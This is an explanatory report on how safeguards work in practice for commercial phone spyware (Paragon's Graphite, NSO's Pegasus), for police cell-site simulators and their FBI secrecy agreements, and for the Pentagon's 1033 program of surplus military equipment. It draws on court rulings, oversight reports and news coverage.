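Commercial spyware is software that secretly takes over a phone. Its makers sell it to police forces and intelligence agencies, and point to conditions that are supposed to prevent abuse. The company vets its customers, and the government of its home country licenses the export. The customer promises to target only serious crime and terrorism, and the company can cut off a customer that breaks the promise.

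Paragon Solutions and NSO Group, both founded in Israel, show how these conditions work in practice. Paragon, which sells spyware called Graphite, stopped serving Italy in 2025 after WhatsApp warned journalists and activists that their phones had been targeted. NSO, which sells the older Pegasus spyware, has a longer record of scandals and lawsuits. In the best-documented cases, messaging companies, phone makers and outside researchers exposed the surveillance before the seller took any public action.

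### What the seller requires and what it can see

Israel treats spyware as a defense export, so companies there need a license from the Defense Ministry to sell it abroad. Since December 2021, the ministry has required buyers to sign a declaration that they will use the spyware only against terrorism and serious crime. The ministry does not normally publish individual licenses, so outsiders have little way to tell how often it refuses or withdraws one over misuse.

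Paragon presents its vetting as stricter than its competitors'. *Virtue or Vice?* (2025), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, cites a Paragon executive who said in 2021 that authoritarian governments would never be customers.

COPASIR, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's intelligence services, published terms of Paragon's Italian contracts in its *Relazione sull’utilizzo dello spyware « Graphite » da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025). The foreign intelligence agency, AISE, signed its contract in December 2023, and the domestic agency, AISI, had similar terms. The contract prohibited using Graphite, Paragon's spyware, against journalists, human rights activists, and targets from certain countries. The license did not cover turning on a phone's microphone or camera, or copying its photo gallery.

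A company can build some of these limits into its software, for example by leaving out the microphone function or blocking certain country codes. But software cannot identify a journalist from a phone number, so the company has to rely on the customer to obey a ban on targeting journalists.

Graphite records each operation in an audit log that the customer cannot delete. But the log is on the customer's servers, and Paragon told COPASIR that it does not know whom its customers target. An intelligence agency would be unlikely to buy a system that showed a foreign company its targets. Paragon, like Microsoft with its Israeli military customer, therefore has to learn of misuse from someone else.

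### How the Italian cases came to light

WhatsApp encrypts messages on their way between phones, so spyware reads them on the phone itself. To install the Graphite spyware, an operator added the target to a WhatsApp group and sent a PDF. The phone automatically generated a preview, which ran the malicious code without the target having to tap anything.

According to COPASIR, the WhatsApp flaw that allowed this dated from March 2023. WhatsApp noticed suspicious activity in October 2024, identified the flaw on December 11 and closed it six days later. Citizen Lab had meanwhile received a tip about one of Paragon's servers, used that server's security certificates to find others, and passed the results to WhatsApp's owner, Meta. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp sent warnings to about 90 users in several countries, seven of whom had Italian numbers.

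One of them was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the news site Fanpage. Two others, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, founded an organization that rescues migrants at sea. Citizen Lab found traces of Graphite on both founders' phones but not on Cancellato's, although Android's patchy logs may not preserve such traces.

In April, Apple warned another group of users. Citizen Lab's *Graphite Caught* reported forensic evidence that someone had targeted the iPhones of Cancellato's colleague Ciro Pellegrino and a prominent European journalist who asked to remain anonymous. Logs on both phones contained the same attacker account. Each spyware customer normally has its own infrastructure, so the researchers concluded that a single customer, which they could not identify, had targeted both journalists.

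The Italian government first denied knowing about the affair, then confirmed on February 12 that it was a customer. COPASIR later established that the intelligence services had used Graphite on Casarini and Caccia with official authorization. It accepted the argument that this had not breached the contract, because the services had targeted the men over possible links to irregular migration, not as human rights activists.

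A clause like this needs some exception, because being an activist should not protect someone who is smuggling people. But Casarini and Caccia's activism is largely bringing migrants to shore. If the customer can classify that work as a migration matter, in secret and without asking the seller, the clause barely protects activists like them.

Italian law also had a gap. The services needed a senior prosecutor's approval to intercept live messages, but only the prime minister's office had to approve copying messages stored on a phone. Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled in 2023 that stored messages count as correspondence, which the constitution protects. COPASIR therefore suggested extending the prosecutor's role to stored messages.

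The committee says the operation against the two men ended in May 2024 but dates the authorization to use Graphite in it to September 5, so the timeline is unclear.

Cancellato's case remains unsolved. Committee members searched for his number in Graphite's database and audit log at both agencies and found nothing. They noted that Paragon's terms did not stop foreign customers from targeting Italian numbers. The search is good evidence that the two agencies did not use Graphite on him, provided the logs are complete.

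Prosecutors in Rome and Naples commissioned their own examination of seven people's phones and received the results in March 2026, according to Cronache della Campania's *Paragon case* (2026). *Forensic Report Finds Three Phones Hit in Single Night*, a summary on the news aggregator Particle.news, says the experts found traces consistent with Graphite on the phones of Cancellato, Casarini and Caccia, all from the early hours of December 14, 2024. It also says AISI's logs showed no link to Cancellato. If both details are right, either two customers targeted these phones on the same night or the logs are incomplete.

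### Where Italy and Paragon disagree

Paragon and the Italian authorities give different accounts of how their relationship ended.

| Question | Paragon | Italian authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Who ended the contracts? | Paragon, after Italy declined a check on Cancellato's case | Not Paragon alone; both sides first agreed to a suspension |
| Did anyone break the terms? | It suspected misuse beyond what the contract allowed | The services complied with the law and the license |
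| Why was there no joint check? | Italy turned down its offer | The check would have been invasive, and the committee searched the logs itself |

The Guardian reported on February 6, 2025, that Paragon had already cancelled its contracts with Italy. Six days later, a minister told parliament that the systems were still active, and on February 14 the government announced a joint suspension with Paragon. According to COPASIR, the suspension applied to new targets. In June, Paragon said that it had cancelled the contracts because the authorities rejected its proposed check, according to LaPresse (2025). Italy's intelligence coordination department denied that Paragon had made the decision alone. The accounts may partly describe different steps, since a company can give notice of cancellation while its software is still running.

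Italy's objection to the check is understandable, since a foreign company's technicians would have been searching a spy agency's records. Il Sole 24 Ore quotes the intelligence services as calling the check "invasive, unverifiable in its scope, results and method". But if a customer can refuse such a check, the seller cannot investigate and can only end the service on suspicion.

Paragon said in June 2025 that it would cooperate with any investigation if Italian authorities officially asked. A year later, it had not answered the requests that Italian prosecutors had sent to Israel, according to *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* (Violante, 2026).

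COPASIR's *Relazione sull’attività svolta dal 1° gennaio al 31 dicembre 2025* (2026) repeats that the committee found no violations in the original cases. The committee has since looked into suspected intrusions involving other journalists and well-known figures in Italian business and finance. For these later cases, the report cites the government's confirmation that the services acted lawfully and does not mention any new search of the logs.

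### A change of owner and the ICE contract

During this period, the Florida investment firm AE Industrial Partners also bought Paragon, an Israeli company, in a deal reportedly worth $500 million upfront. All of Paragon's shares moved to a new American company on December 13, 2024, and AE planned to merge Paragon with REDLattice, an American cybersecurity company. A sale like this can change which rules apply, even though it does not alter the software or move it to a new user.

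A March 2023 executive order restricts US agencies' use of commercial spyware. According to the digital rights group Access Now, it prohibits tools that pose significant "counterintelligence or security risks" to the United States, or significant risks of improper use by a foreign government or person.

ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon's American branch on September 27, 2024. The government suspended it on October 8 so that the White House could review whether it complied with the order. ICE lifted the suspension on August 30, 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine's *ICE Reinstates Contract with Spyware Vendor Paragon* reports.

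Cooper Quintin, a technologist at EFF, called this an "end run around the executive order", because the purchase reportedly allowed ICE to treat Paragon as no longer under foreign control. The change of ownership could be a legitimate reason to reassess the counterintelligence risk, because a foreign owner might learn whom American agents were targeting, and an American owner is easier for US authorities to supervise.

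But new shareholders do not change how foreign customers use a product. The evidence from Italy emerged while the contract was suspended, so the risk of improper use abroad looked greater in August 2025 than when the review began. Access Now also noted that restarting the contract did not prove that anyone had completed the review.

The contract closed on January 20, 2026. In May, DHS said that ICE had "no relationship" with Paragon or the company that had acquired it. According to Wyoming Public Media's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026), DHS declined to say whether ICE could still use Paragon's tools, for instance through a third party, or whether ICE used another spyware company.

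These questions matter because another agency or a contractor could run Graphite and give ICE the results, much as local police run license plate searches for federal agents. Procurement records also list "perpetual license software" as part of the purchase, and closing a contract does not necessarily end a perpetual license. But an old copy would lose much of its value without Paragon's help. Quintin explains that Graphite needs an unpatched flaw to get into an up-to-date phone, and that such flaws are expensive.

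ICE uses some commercial spyware. In April 2026, its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress in a letter that he had approved a tool for use against drug traffickers and foreign terrorist organizations, and had certified that it complied with the 2023 order. Access Now identifies the tool as Paragon's, but according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Lyons did not name any companies in the letter.

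### The longer record of Pegasus

NSO's *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021) stated that the company had cut off five customers for misuse since 2016, giving up more than $100 million in revenue. NSO had about 60 customers at the time. The figures suggest that it sometimes enforced its terms at real cost, but it did not name the five customers, so outsiders cannot check how serious the misuse was or how long it lasted.

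Later that year, the US Commerce Department added NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, to a trade blacklist because customers had misused their products, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The United States, one of Israel's closest allies, therefore did not treat an Israeli export license as a sufficient safeguard.

Selling only to democracies did not solve the problem either. In Poland, the anti-corruption agency used Pegasus on Krzysztof Brejza while he was running an opposition election campaign. In *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026), Brejza says the operators took 85,000 messages and that national television broadcast altered versions of some of them.

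The most important court case against NSO involves roughly 1,400 WhatsApp users whom Pegasus operators targeted in 2019. In late 2024, Phyllis Hamilton, a federal judge in California, held NSO liable for computer hacking and for breaching its contract with WhatsApp. She also sanctioned the company for withholding evidence, according to EPIC. The ruling means that a spyware company cannot always shift responsibility for its product to the government that bought it. The contract was WhatsApp's terms of service, so the ruling did not enforce the promises that NSO's customers make.

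CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that in October 2025 Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages a jury had awarded earlier that year from $167.3 million to $4 million, but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The ban may therefore threaten NSO more than the damages do, although it doesn't cover other ways of breaking into a phone.

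NSO appealed the findings on liability, the ban and the damages. In December 2025, Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal. Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) describes a brief the institute filed in the appeal in May 2026. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December.

WhatsApp has already had trouble enforcing the ban. It accused NSO in June 2026 of targeting users again, but on October 16 Hamilton declined to hold NSO in contempt. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that WhatsApp relied on testimony from a single security engineer, and that Hamilton found the company had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. WhatsApp may have feared that more detail would teach spyware companies how to avoid detection.

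Individual victims have had less success in court. Pegasus operators targeted journalists at the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro at least 226 times in 2020 and 2021. The journalists wanted NSO to identify the customer responsible, but a federal judge in California dismissed their case in September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*).

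Greek prosecutors got further against sellers of another spyware product, Predator. In February 2026, a court convicted four executives linked to its maker, Intellexa. Rijtano describes this as the first criminal conviction of its kind in Europe. However, the sentences are suspended pending appeal, and nobody has identified the officials or others who ordered the surveillance.

### Who found the surveillance, and how soon

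The delay between an attack and the first warning has ranged from weeks to years.

| Target | When the attack happened | Who made it known | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 WhatsApp users (Pegasus) | 2019 | WhatsApp, which sued the same year | Months |
| David Yambio, a refugee advocate in Italy (spyware not identified) | June 2024 | Apple, in November 2024 | Five months |
| Casarini and Caccia (Graphite) | From December 2024, possibly earlier | WhatsApp, in January 2025 | Six weeks |
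| Anonymous European journalist (Graphite) | January and early February 2025 | Apple, in April 2025 | Three months |
| Giorgia Linardi of the rescue group Sea-Watch (spyware not identified) | May to August 2021 | Sea-Watch, in November 2026 | Five years |

Globalist's *Giorgia Linardi di Sea-Watch spiata con uno spyware* (2026) gives the dates for Linardi. In these cases, the first public warning never came from the seller, the government that licensed the export or the customer's own oversight body. COPASIR began its inquiry only after the press had reported WhatsApp's warnings.

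These cases probably make sellers look less vigilant than they are, because a company that cuts off a customer has little reason to announce it. Outsiders may not have noticed some of NSO's five terminations. Still, Paragon says it cannot see its customers' targets, and Italy showed that a customer can refuse to let it check. Paragon could end the service within days of a public scandal, but it had no reliable way to detect misuse before it became public.

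WhatsApp and Apple are in a better position because their engineers can study attacks on their own products and warn users without the spyware customer's permission. They can also fix the flaw for all users, whichever government is exploiting it. But they can't tell from an attack whether the spyware is being misused, so a journalist and a drug trafficker under lawful investigation would get the same warning. This worried COPASIR, which asked the Italian parliament and government to consider having an official body check whether surveillance is lawful before a company warns the target. Such a rule could protect genuine investigations, but it would also have let the Italian state decide whether WhatsApp could warn Casarini and Caccia.

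## Phone trackers passed from federal agents to local police

Police can also track a phone without putting spyware on it. A cell-site simulator, often called a Stingray after its best-known model, is a suitcase-sized radio that imitates a phone company's tower. Nearby phones connect to it and send it identifying information, which helps officers find a particular phone. According to the ACLU (2015), US authorities had used simulators since the mid-1990s, and more than 50 state and local agencies had bought them by October 2015.

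The FBI protected its methods by making local police sign agreements to keep the phone trackers secret, even in court. In September 2015 the Justice Department began requiring its own agents to get a search warrant to use them. The rule did not cover local police working alone, so the public's protection from local use depended largely on state legislatures and courts.

### How the device finds a phone

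A phone looks for the tower with the strongest signal. The simulator broadcasts a stronger signal than the real towers, so phones in range respond to it with a unique identifying number, as they would to any tower.

One use of cell-site simulators described in the Department of Justice's 2015 policy is to locate a suspect's phone when agents already know its number. The simulator picks out the phone and measures the strength and direction of its signal. A Tallahassee officer who tracked a phone this way testified that he "quite literally stood in front of every door and window" of a large apartment complex until he found the right apartment.

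If agents know the suspect but not the phone, they can collect numbers in several places the suspect visits and look for one that appears each time. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 bystanders' phones are in range at each place, and that a bystander at one place has a 1% chance of being at each of the others. About ten bystanders' phones would still match after two places, and probably none after three. By then the agents would have collected the numbers of nearly 3,000 people to identify one phone.

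The Justice Department requires its agents to set up simulators not to collect the content of calls or messages. Some versions can intercept content, according to the ACLU, so this protection depends partly on how an agency configures its device. Simulators can also interrupt phone service nearby.

### The spread to local police

Manufacturers first designed simulators for military and intelligence agencies. The Harris Corporation of Florida was the main supplier to American police. By 2010 it was negotiating with the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, over sales to state and local forces. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that Harris itself asked for a license condition requiring police to coordinate with the FBI. The FBI then used that role to require police forces to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could acquire a simulator.

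Many local forces bought the devices with federal grants, whereas the Pentagon supplies surplus military equipment directly. By October 2016, public records and lawsuits had shown that state or local agencies used the devices in 23 states and the District of Columbia. According to a congressional report cited by ExecutiveGov, the Justice Department had 310 of them and DHS had 124, at a combined cost of at least $95 million, or roughly $220,000 each.

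### What the secrecy agreements did in court

The New York Civil Liberties Union won a court ruling in March 2015 that led to the release of an unredacted agreement between the FBI and the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York. The agreement's 11 conditions included training requirements and a duty not to disclose information about the phone trackers in response to public records requests. The sheriff's office could not provide "any information" about the equipment in a civil or criminal proceeding, beyond the evidence the equipment had produced. If disclosure might compromise the technology, the office would "at the request of the FBI, seek dismissal of the case".

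PBS's *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* reports that Baltimore officers read the agreement as an instruction to withhold evidence from the court and ignore subpoenas. In November 2014 a Baltimore detective told a defense lawyer, "I can't discuss it, sir. It's a nondisclosure agreement." The following April another Baltimore detective, Emmanuel Cabreja, testified that his department had used simulators about 4,300 times since 2007, or roughly ten times a week.

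In Tallahassee, prosecutors had a strong case against men accused of robbing a drug dealer at gunpoint in 2013, a charge that carried a minimum of nearly three years in prison. When the judge demanded to know how the police had found the suspects so quickly, prosecutors offered the men probation instead of explaining.

In May 2015, the FBI gave a different account of the agreements. According to HeraldNet's *FBI clarifies rules on cellphone-tracking devices* (2015), the bureau said the agreements protected only sensitive details of how a simulator worked and did not prevent police from disclosing that they had used one. It also said that it would ask police to drop a case only as a "last resort" and had never done so.

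That may well be what the FBI intended, but a detective who had promised not to provide "any information" about the equipment could reasonably conclude that he should not mention it. The dismissal clause could also affect cases even if the FBI never invoked it, because prosecutors might drop a case to avoid the question.

Some secrecy is legitimate, because a suspect who knows exactly what a simulator can do may find a way around it. But judges can review sensitive technical details in private, provided someone tells them that the police used the device.

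### The 2015 warrant rule

Before 2015, federal agents often used simulators under a pen register order, a court order named after a device that recorded dialed numbers. To get one, the government only has to certify that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. A search warrant requires probable cause, meaning enough facts for a reasonable person to expect the search to turn up evidence of a crime.

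The new policy required a warrant except in emergencies and a few other "exceptional circumstances". Agents also had to tell the judge how the device worked and that it would collect data from bystanders' phones. When looking for a known phone, they had to delete all data as soon as they found the phone, and at least once a day. When identifying an unknown phone, they could keep bystanders' data for up to 30 days.

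The policy covered federal agents who used a simulator to help local police. LAist's *New Cellphone Surveillance Safeguards Imposed On Federal Law Enforcement* reports that it also covered local investigators on federal task forces. But the policy did not apply to state and local departments that used simulators on their own.

| Who uses the simulator | Does the 2015 policy require a warrant? |
|---|---|
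| Justice Department agents, in their own case | Yes, with exceptions |
| Justice Department agents, helping local police | Yes, with exceptions |
| Local officers on a federal task force | Yes, with exceptions |
| Local police, with their own device | No; state law and the courts decide |

The FBI could hardly have required local police to get warrants when it first wrote the secrecy agreements, because its own agents were still using the weaker orders. After September 2015, though, the federal government could have made warrants a condition of grants or FBI approval. The FBI had already claimed a right to have local cases dismissed, which weakens the objection that states should decide how their police conduct investigations.

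Even within the federal government, the policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a defendant cannot win a case merely by showing that agents ignored it. The department can also change or withdraw it without asking Congress, as DHS did with its directive on face recognition.

### A state law and a state court ruling

In May 2015, four months before the federal policy, Washington State enacted a law requiring a warrant for cell-site simulators. The police must state the type of device, the target's phone number and the area they intend to cover, and must delete the data they collect from bystanders. The law applies to local police regardless of any agreement they have with the FBI.

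In Maryland, the change came from the courts. Baltimore police got a pen register order, then used a Hailstorm, a newer simulator, to track a man named Andrews to a house. A trial court threw out evidence from the search, and an appeals court upheld that decision in March 2016. The Intercept's *Maryland Appellate Court Rebukes Police for Concealing Use of Stingrays* (2016) quotes an ACLU lawyer who called it the country's first appellate opinion to fully address whether police must tell a judge about the simulator and get a warrant based on probable cause.

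A ruling like this gives police a strong reason to comply, since they may lose their evidence if they don't. But that incentive depends on a defense lawyer finding out about the device, which the secrecy agreements had made difficult. A statute can set rules in advance, including for bystanders who will never appear in court.

Many other states had no such protection. A congressional staff report in December 2016 found that no uniform standards governed state and local use, and that many states and localities still used standards lower than probable cause, according to the Benton Institute's *Police Use of Phony Cellphone Towers Needs to be Reined In*. The report recommended a national law.

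### Whether federal agencies followed their own rules

DHS adopted its own simulator policy in October 2015. In February 2023 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that the Secret Service and HSI, the investigative division of ICE, had still sometimes broken the law in investigations during fiscal years 2020 and 2021.

Both agencies obtained the required search warrants in the cases the auditors reviewed. In urgent cases, agents may skip the warrant but still need a pen register order. In an emergency, they can start without the order if they apply for one within 48 hours. Both agencies failed to get these orders in some urgent cases. The Record's *Secret Service, ICE carried out illegal stingray surveillance, government watchdog says* reports that some HSI operations had no court authorization at all.

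The audit cannot provide an error rate because the number of unlawful uses is not public. It does show that agents followed the rule on ordinary warrants much more reliably than the rule on emergencies. An agent who needs a warrant must go to a judge before switching on the device, while an agent in an emergency must remember to do the paperwork after finding the suspect.

Some of the failures occurred when federal agents were helping local police. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2023) quotes the auditors' finding that the agencies relied on their partners to obtain the court orders and had too little guidance on making sure they did. In cases involving one Secret Service field office, county judges did not think an emergency order was necessary once the surveillance had begun, even though the federal agents were subject to a stricter rule.

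HSI also had no approved privacy impact assessment for simulators during those two years, although DHS's privacy office had told it to submit one. The department approved an assessment on January 24, 2022, but the auditors doubted that it addressed the privacy risks. The agencies could not always document that a supervisor had approved a use or that agents had deleted the data afterward. DHS accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

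These findings suggest that local police might still have had problems if they had copied federal practice. But the federal rules let auditors check whether agents were following them. A local force with no written policy and no outside auditor could have the same problems without anybody noticing.

### Secrecy terms after 2018

In 2021 the ACLU asked the FBI whether it still required nondisclosure agreements. The FBI at first refused to confirm or deny that it had relevant records, and released them only after the ACLU sued. The records from after 2018 contained no indication that police still had to sign an agreement to buy their own simulator. They are incomplete evidence, but the requirement could plausibly have changed. Harris's successor, L3Harris, had stopped selling simulators to local police, and some departments turned to devices made by the Canadian company Octasic. The license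 condition Harris had requested may not have applied to a different manufacturer.

The FBI still imposed secrecy on police who wanted help from its own simulators. In a May 14, 2020 email about an urgent request, it required the other agency to contact it before publicly using any information about the assistance. The FBI said it would use "all appropriate legal means" to limit testimony about the technology. The agency could use the results only as a lead, not as primary evidence in affidavits, hearings or trials, and had to confirm the target's location by another method that it could present in court.

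These terms allow police to tell a judge about the simulator when they ask for permission to use it. But if officers then confirm the location by watching the house, they can mention only that surveillance when they apply for a warrant to search it. The second judge and the defense may never learn how the police knew which house to watch. Police who borrow the FBI's device are therefore subject to both the 2015 policy, which requires a warrant in most cases, and the FBI's terms, which make the result harder to challenge.

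### Purchases and a refusal in 2026

Police are still buying simulators. The Drive's *How Texas Police Spent $4.5 Million on Four Chevy Tahoes* (2026) describes a Texas state police order for FalcoNet, a system made by the Israeli company Cognyte. The $4,487,500 order included four vehicles, equipment for 5G phones and versions that officers can carry in a backpack. The state police made it an emergency purchase, but the request they released did not explain the emergency, according to Carscoops' *Texas Police Paid $4.5 Million For Four Chevy Tahoes* (2026).

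The New York City Police Department planned to buy FalcoNet too, under a three-year contract worth up to about $750,000. The City Record's *FalcoNet Products, training, warranty and support services* (2025) announced the plan, and civil liberties groups and council members objected. The Jerusalem Post's *Following protest* reports that the department conceded in October 2026 that the purchase did not qualify for a no-bid contract, though Cognyte can still bid. The department had clarified its own rules in February, when it replaced references to a "court order" with "search warrant" in NYPD's *Cell-Site Simulators* (2026).

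Neither purchase was kept secret in the way the Erie County agreement required. The city had to publish its intention to buy, so New Yorkers could object before their police signed a contract.

A federal case in Akron, Ohio, shows what a warrant requirement can add. On June 15, 2026, the government asked a magistrate judge for permission to use a simulator around the clock for up to 30 days to identify a suspect's phone. It listed five kinds of location, including the suspect's home and two densely populated places. The judge accepted that the government had probable cause to believe the suspect was using an unknown phone in criminal activity, but refused the warrant. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Federal Officers Who Wanted To Run A Stingray Device* (2026) describes the judge's concern that agents could follow the movements of thousands of uninvolved people. Under the older type of order,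 the government would only have had to certify that the information was relevant. Because the application disclosed the device and how long agents would use it, the judge could weigh the effect on everyone else in range.

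## Surplus military equipment given to police

Police also get used equipment directly from the Pentagon, including office furniture, rifles and armored trucks. The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA), which manages the military's supplies, provides it through the 1033 program, named after a section of a defense law passed in 1996. According to the DLA's *LESO Public Information*, the program has transferred equipment that originally cost more than $8.4 billion, and more than 8,800 law enforcement agencies have enrolled. Around 6,300 were taking part in February 2025, according to the DLA's *LESO/1033 Program FAQs*.

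The dollar figure is what the military originally paid for the equipment, sometimes decades ago, so it is worth much less today. Small arms make up less than 2% of the transfers and tactical vehicles less than 1%.

Presidents, Congress and DLA have all set safeguards for the program. Congress's rules have stayed in force since 2015, while two presidents' rules lasted less than three years each. DLA tracks where the equipment is much more closely than how police use it. In 2026, it began to give up ownership of some of the weapons.

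### Who can apply and what they promise

A government agency can apply for the equipment if its main job is enforcing the law and it has paid officers who can make arrests. The Missouri Department of Public Safety's *State Plan of Operation* (2025), the agreement that police forces in Missouri sign, requires at least one full-time officer and excludes prisons, fire departments and private security. A coordinator appointed by the governor reviews each request from state and local police before it goes to DLA. The equipment is free, but the police force receiving it pays for shipping and upkeep.

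The rules depend on whether an item is "controlled". The military gives each item a code that shows how thoroughly it must destroy the item before disposal. The governing statute, *Excess personal property* in the U.S. Code, defines controlled property as anything with one of six such codes. Controlled property includes small arms, armored vehicles and night-vision equipment. Everything else, such as tools and sleeping bags, is property DLA would sell to the public, and the police department soon owns it outright.

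The Pentagon has traditionally lent controlled property to police. Under the Missouri agreement, it keeps ownership "in perpetuity" and can recall an item at any time. The police department promises not to sell the property or lend it without permission, and to give it up when it no longer needs it. Foreign governments that buy American weapons make similar promises.

Each year, the department must also certify that:

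- its city council, mayor or other local authority has approved its participation;
- it has public protocols for using controlled property, supervising that use and evaluating the results;
- it trains the relevant staff every year, including on constitutional rights and on calming confrontations.

DLA also limits how much equipment each department can have. A department can generally have one small arm of each type per officer, one Humvee for every three officers and two armored vehicles in total. In 2017 the limit for mine-resistant trucks, the heaviest of these vehicles, was one per department.

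### Presidents' orders and acts of Congress

The program drew wide criticism in 2014, when police in military-style gear confronted protesters in Ferguson, Missouri. In January 2015 President Obama issued an executive order that led to a list of banned equipment. By April 2016, DLA had recalled 126 tracked armored vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. Congress wrote some of the order's other requirements into the defense act for fiscal year 2016.

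| Source of the rule | Main safeguards | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 executive order | Bans on tracked armored vehicles, bayonets, grenade launchers and other items | No; President Trump revoked it in August 2017 |
| Defense act for fiscal 2016 | Local approval, public protocols, annual training, a public website listing transfers | Yes |
| Defense act for fiscal 2021 | Bans on bayonets, most grenades, weaponized tracked combat vehicles and weaponized drones; training on rights and de-escalation | Yes |
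| 2022 executive order | Limits on how police use armored vehicles; public notice of requests; a ban on silencers | No; Trump revoked it in January 2025 |

After the first revocation, DLA made tracked armored vehicles and bayonets available again whenever the military had spare ones. Congress then banned bayonets by statute. DLA found that only five police agencies still had any, and recalled all 63 bayonets.

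President Biden's 2022 order restored the earlier restrictions and added new ones. DLA recalled 240 silencers and required police to sign an addendum to their agreements. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. On February 5, 2025, DLA canceled the addenda and changed its ordering system to match, and silencers were no longer on the prohibited list.

The addenda were contractual conditions, but they gave the public no protection beyond the order itself. DLA had imposed them under a clause that lets it change the agreement on its own, so it could drop them the same way. Police departments had no reason to object to their removal, which gave the departments more freedom.

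Congress's rules have lasted because a president cannot repeal them, but they are narrower than the executive orders. The 2015 order banned tracked armored vehicles, while the 2021 act bans only "weaponized tracked combat vehicles", so it does not cover unarmed ones. The act also has no equivalent of the 2022 limits on how police use armored vehicles.

DLA points out that many of the bans in both orders repeated its existing policy. Of the kinds of equipment banned in 2015, it had only ever given police the three it recalled, and it had stopped issuing grenade launchers in 1999. The ACLU, which wants to abolish the program, also concluded that the reforms had no impact and that many dangerous items were not banned. The recall figures partly support this conclusion, since most of the recalled items were bayonets. But removing 126 tracked armored vehicles was a real change for the departments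 that had them.

Grenade launchers are an exception to the general pattern. DLA did not resume issuing them in 2017, even though the executive order banning them was no longer in force, because its own older policy still applied. An internal policy can therefore outlast an executive order when nobody in charge wants to change it. But outsiders have little say if the agency later changes its position, as it did in 2026 on who owns the rifles.

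### Counting the equipment and checking its use

The Missouri agreement has detailed rules for tracking rifles. An officer who takes a rifle signs a receipt with its serial number. When the rifle is not with the officer, it must be behind two separate locks. The department counts its equipment every year and must report a lost or stolen rifle within 24 hours. DLA reviews each state every two years and tries to inspect 20% of the state's small arms in person.

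A department found to have broken these rules can lose access to new equipment for at least 60 days or have to return everything it has on loan. Women for Weapons Trade Transparency's *The 1122 Program* (2022) reports that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, was expelled from the 1033 program over nine missing firearms. The group campaigns against the program, but it credits the required audits with accounting for those weapons.

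The rules on use are much thinner:

| | Keeping track of equipment | Using it |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the detailed rules | DLA | Mostly each police department |
| Main evidence | Serial numbers, signed receipts, yearly counts | The department's own yearly certification |
| Routine outside check | Inspections by DLA and the state | None specified for individual uses |
| What triggers a penalty | A missing item or faulty records | A report of suspected abuse |

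The statute requires a department to publish protocols for "appropriate use" but does not define the term. A protocol that let a police chief send an armored truck to any protest could apparently meet this requirement. The state can investigate suspected misuse and suspend a department, but only after someone complains about the misuse or notices it. The agreement's minimum checklist for state reviews covers signed forms, eligibility, inventories and transfer paperwork, but not how officers used the equipment.

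A police department must certify in writing that it will use ammunition from the program only for training. But DLA treats ammunition as a consumable and doesn't inspect it or track it after delivery, so its reviews would not reveal whether officers had used it on patrol.

Local approval is also a weak check because the city council can give general permission once a year without considering particular items. The Policing Project's *The 1033 program and Police militarization*, based on visits to eight police agencies, recommends that local officials approve each request for controlled equipment.

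The 2022 rules had addressed several of these gaps. Under the Defense Logistics Agency's *Addendum to LESO Program State Plan of Operation (SPO)* (2022), police could use armored vehicles only for disasters, active shooters, rescues and terrorism. They could use long-range acoustic devices, which project extremely loud sound over a distance, only to make announcements, not to drive people away. A department had to tell its community and local government what controlled equipment it wanted, normally 30 days before requesting it.

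The addendum also required police departments to record any use of controlled equipment at a demonstration or in an incident that caused death or serious injury. The records had to state who used the equipment, who directed its use and what happened, and departments had to keep them for three years. A police department had to return its controlled equipment if the Justice Department or a court found a pattern of civil rights violations.

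Women for Weapons Trade Transparency cites an NBC News report that police used at least 17 mine-resistant trucks from the program between May 25 and June 20, 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. If the 2022 addendum had been in force, each department would have needed a permitted reason to use its truck, and a written record if it used the truck at a protest. DLA would still have depended on departments to report honestly, because it saw the records only if it asked for them.

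Rules on tracking the equipment are stricter than rules on its use, partly because they are easier to enforce. An inspector can check a serial number in seconds, but deciding whether police needed an armored truck at a protest takes evidence and judgment. DLA is a supply agency, and supervising police tactics in thousands of towns would fall outside its usual work. Still, most people who worry about the program are more concerned about how police will use the equipment than about whether they will lose it.

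### The fictitious agency

Even good tracking depends on giving the equipment to a real police agency. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, tested whether a fake agency could join the program. GAO's *DOD Excess Property* (2017) describes how its investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, set up a website, an email address and a mailing address for it, and applied.

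DLA's staff emailed the investigators questions and asked them to correct part of the form. When the staff asked what law had created the agency, the investigators made one up. DLA then approved the application without calling the agency or visiting its supposed address.

The investigators then requested equipment online. In less than a week, DLA approved the transfer of more than 100 controlled items worth an estimated $1.2 million. They included night-vision goggles, simulated rifles and simulated pipe bombs, some of which could have been made lethal with parts that anyone can buy. An investigator with fake credentials collected the items from three warehouses.

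| Check | What went wrong | Response or recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the applicant real? | Staff relied on email and did not visit or call | DLA revised the form and visited 13 federal agencies in April 2017 |
| Is this person allowed to collect the items? | Two of the three warehouses did not check identification | GAO called for staff to follow the existing rule |
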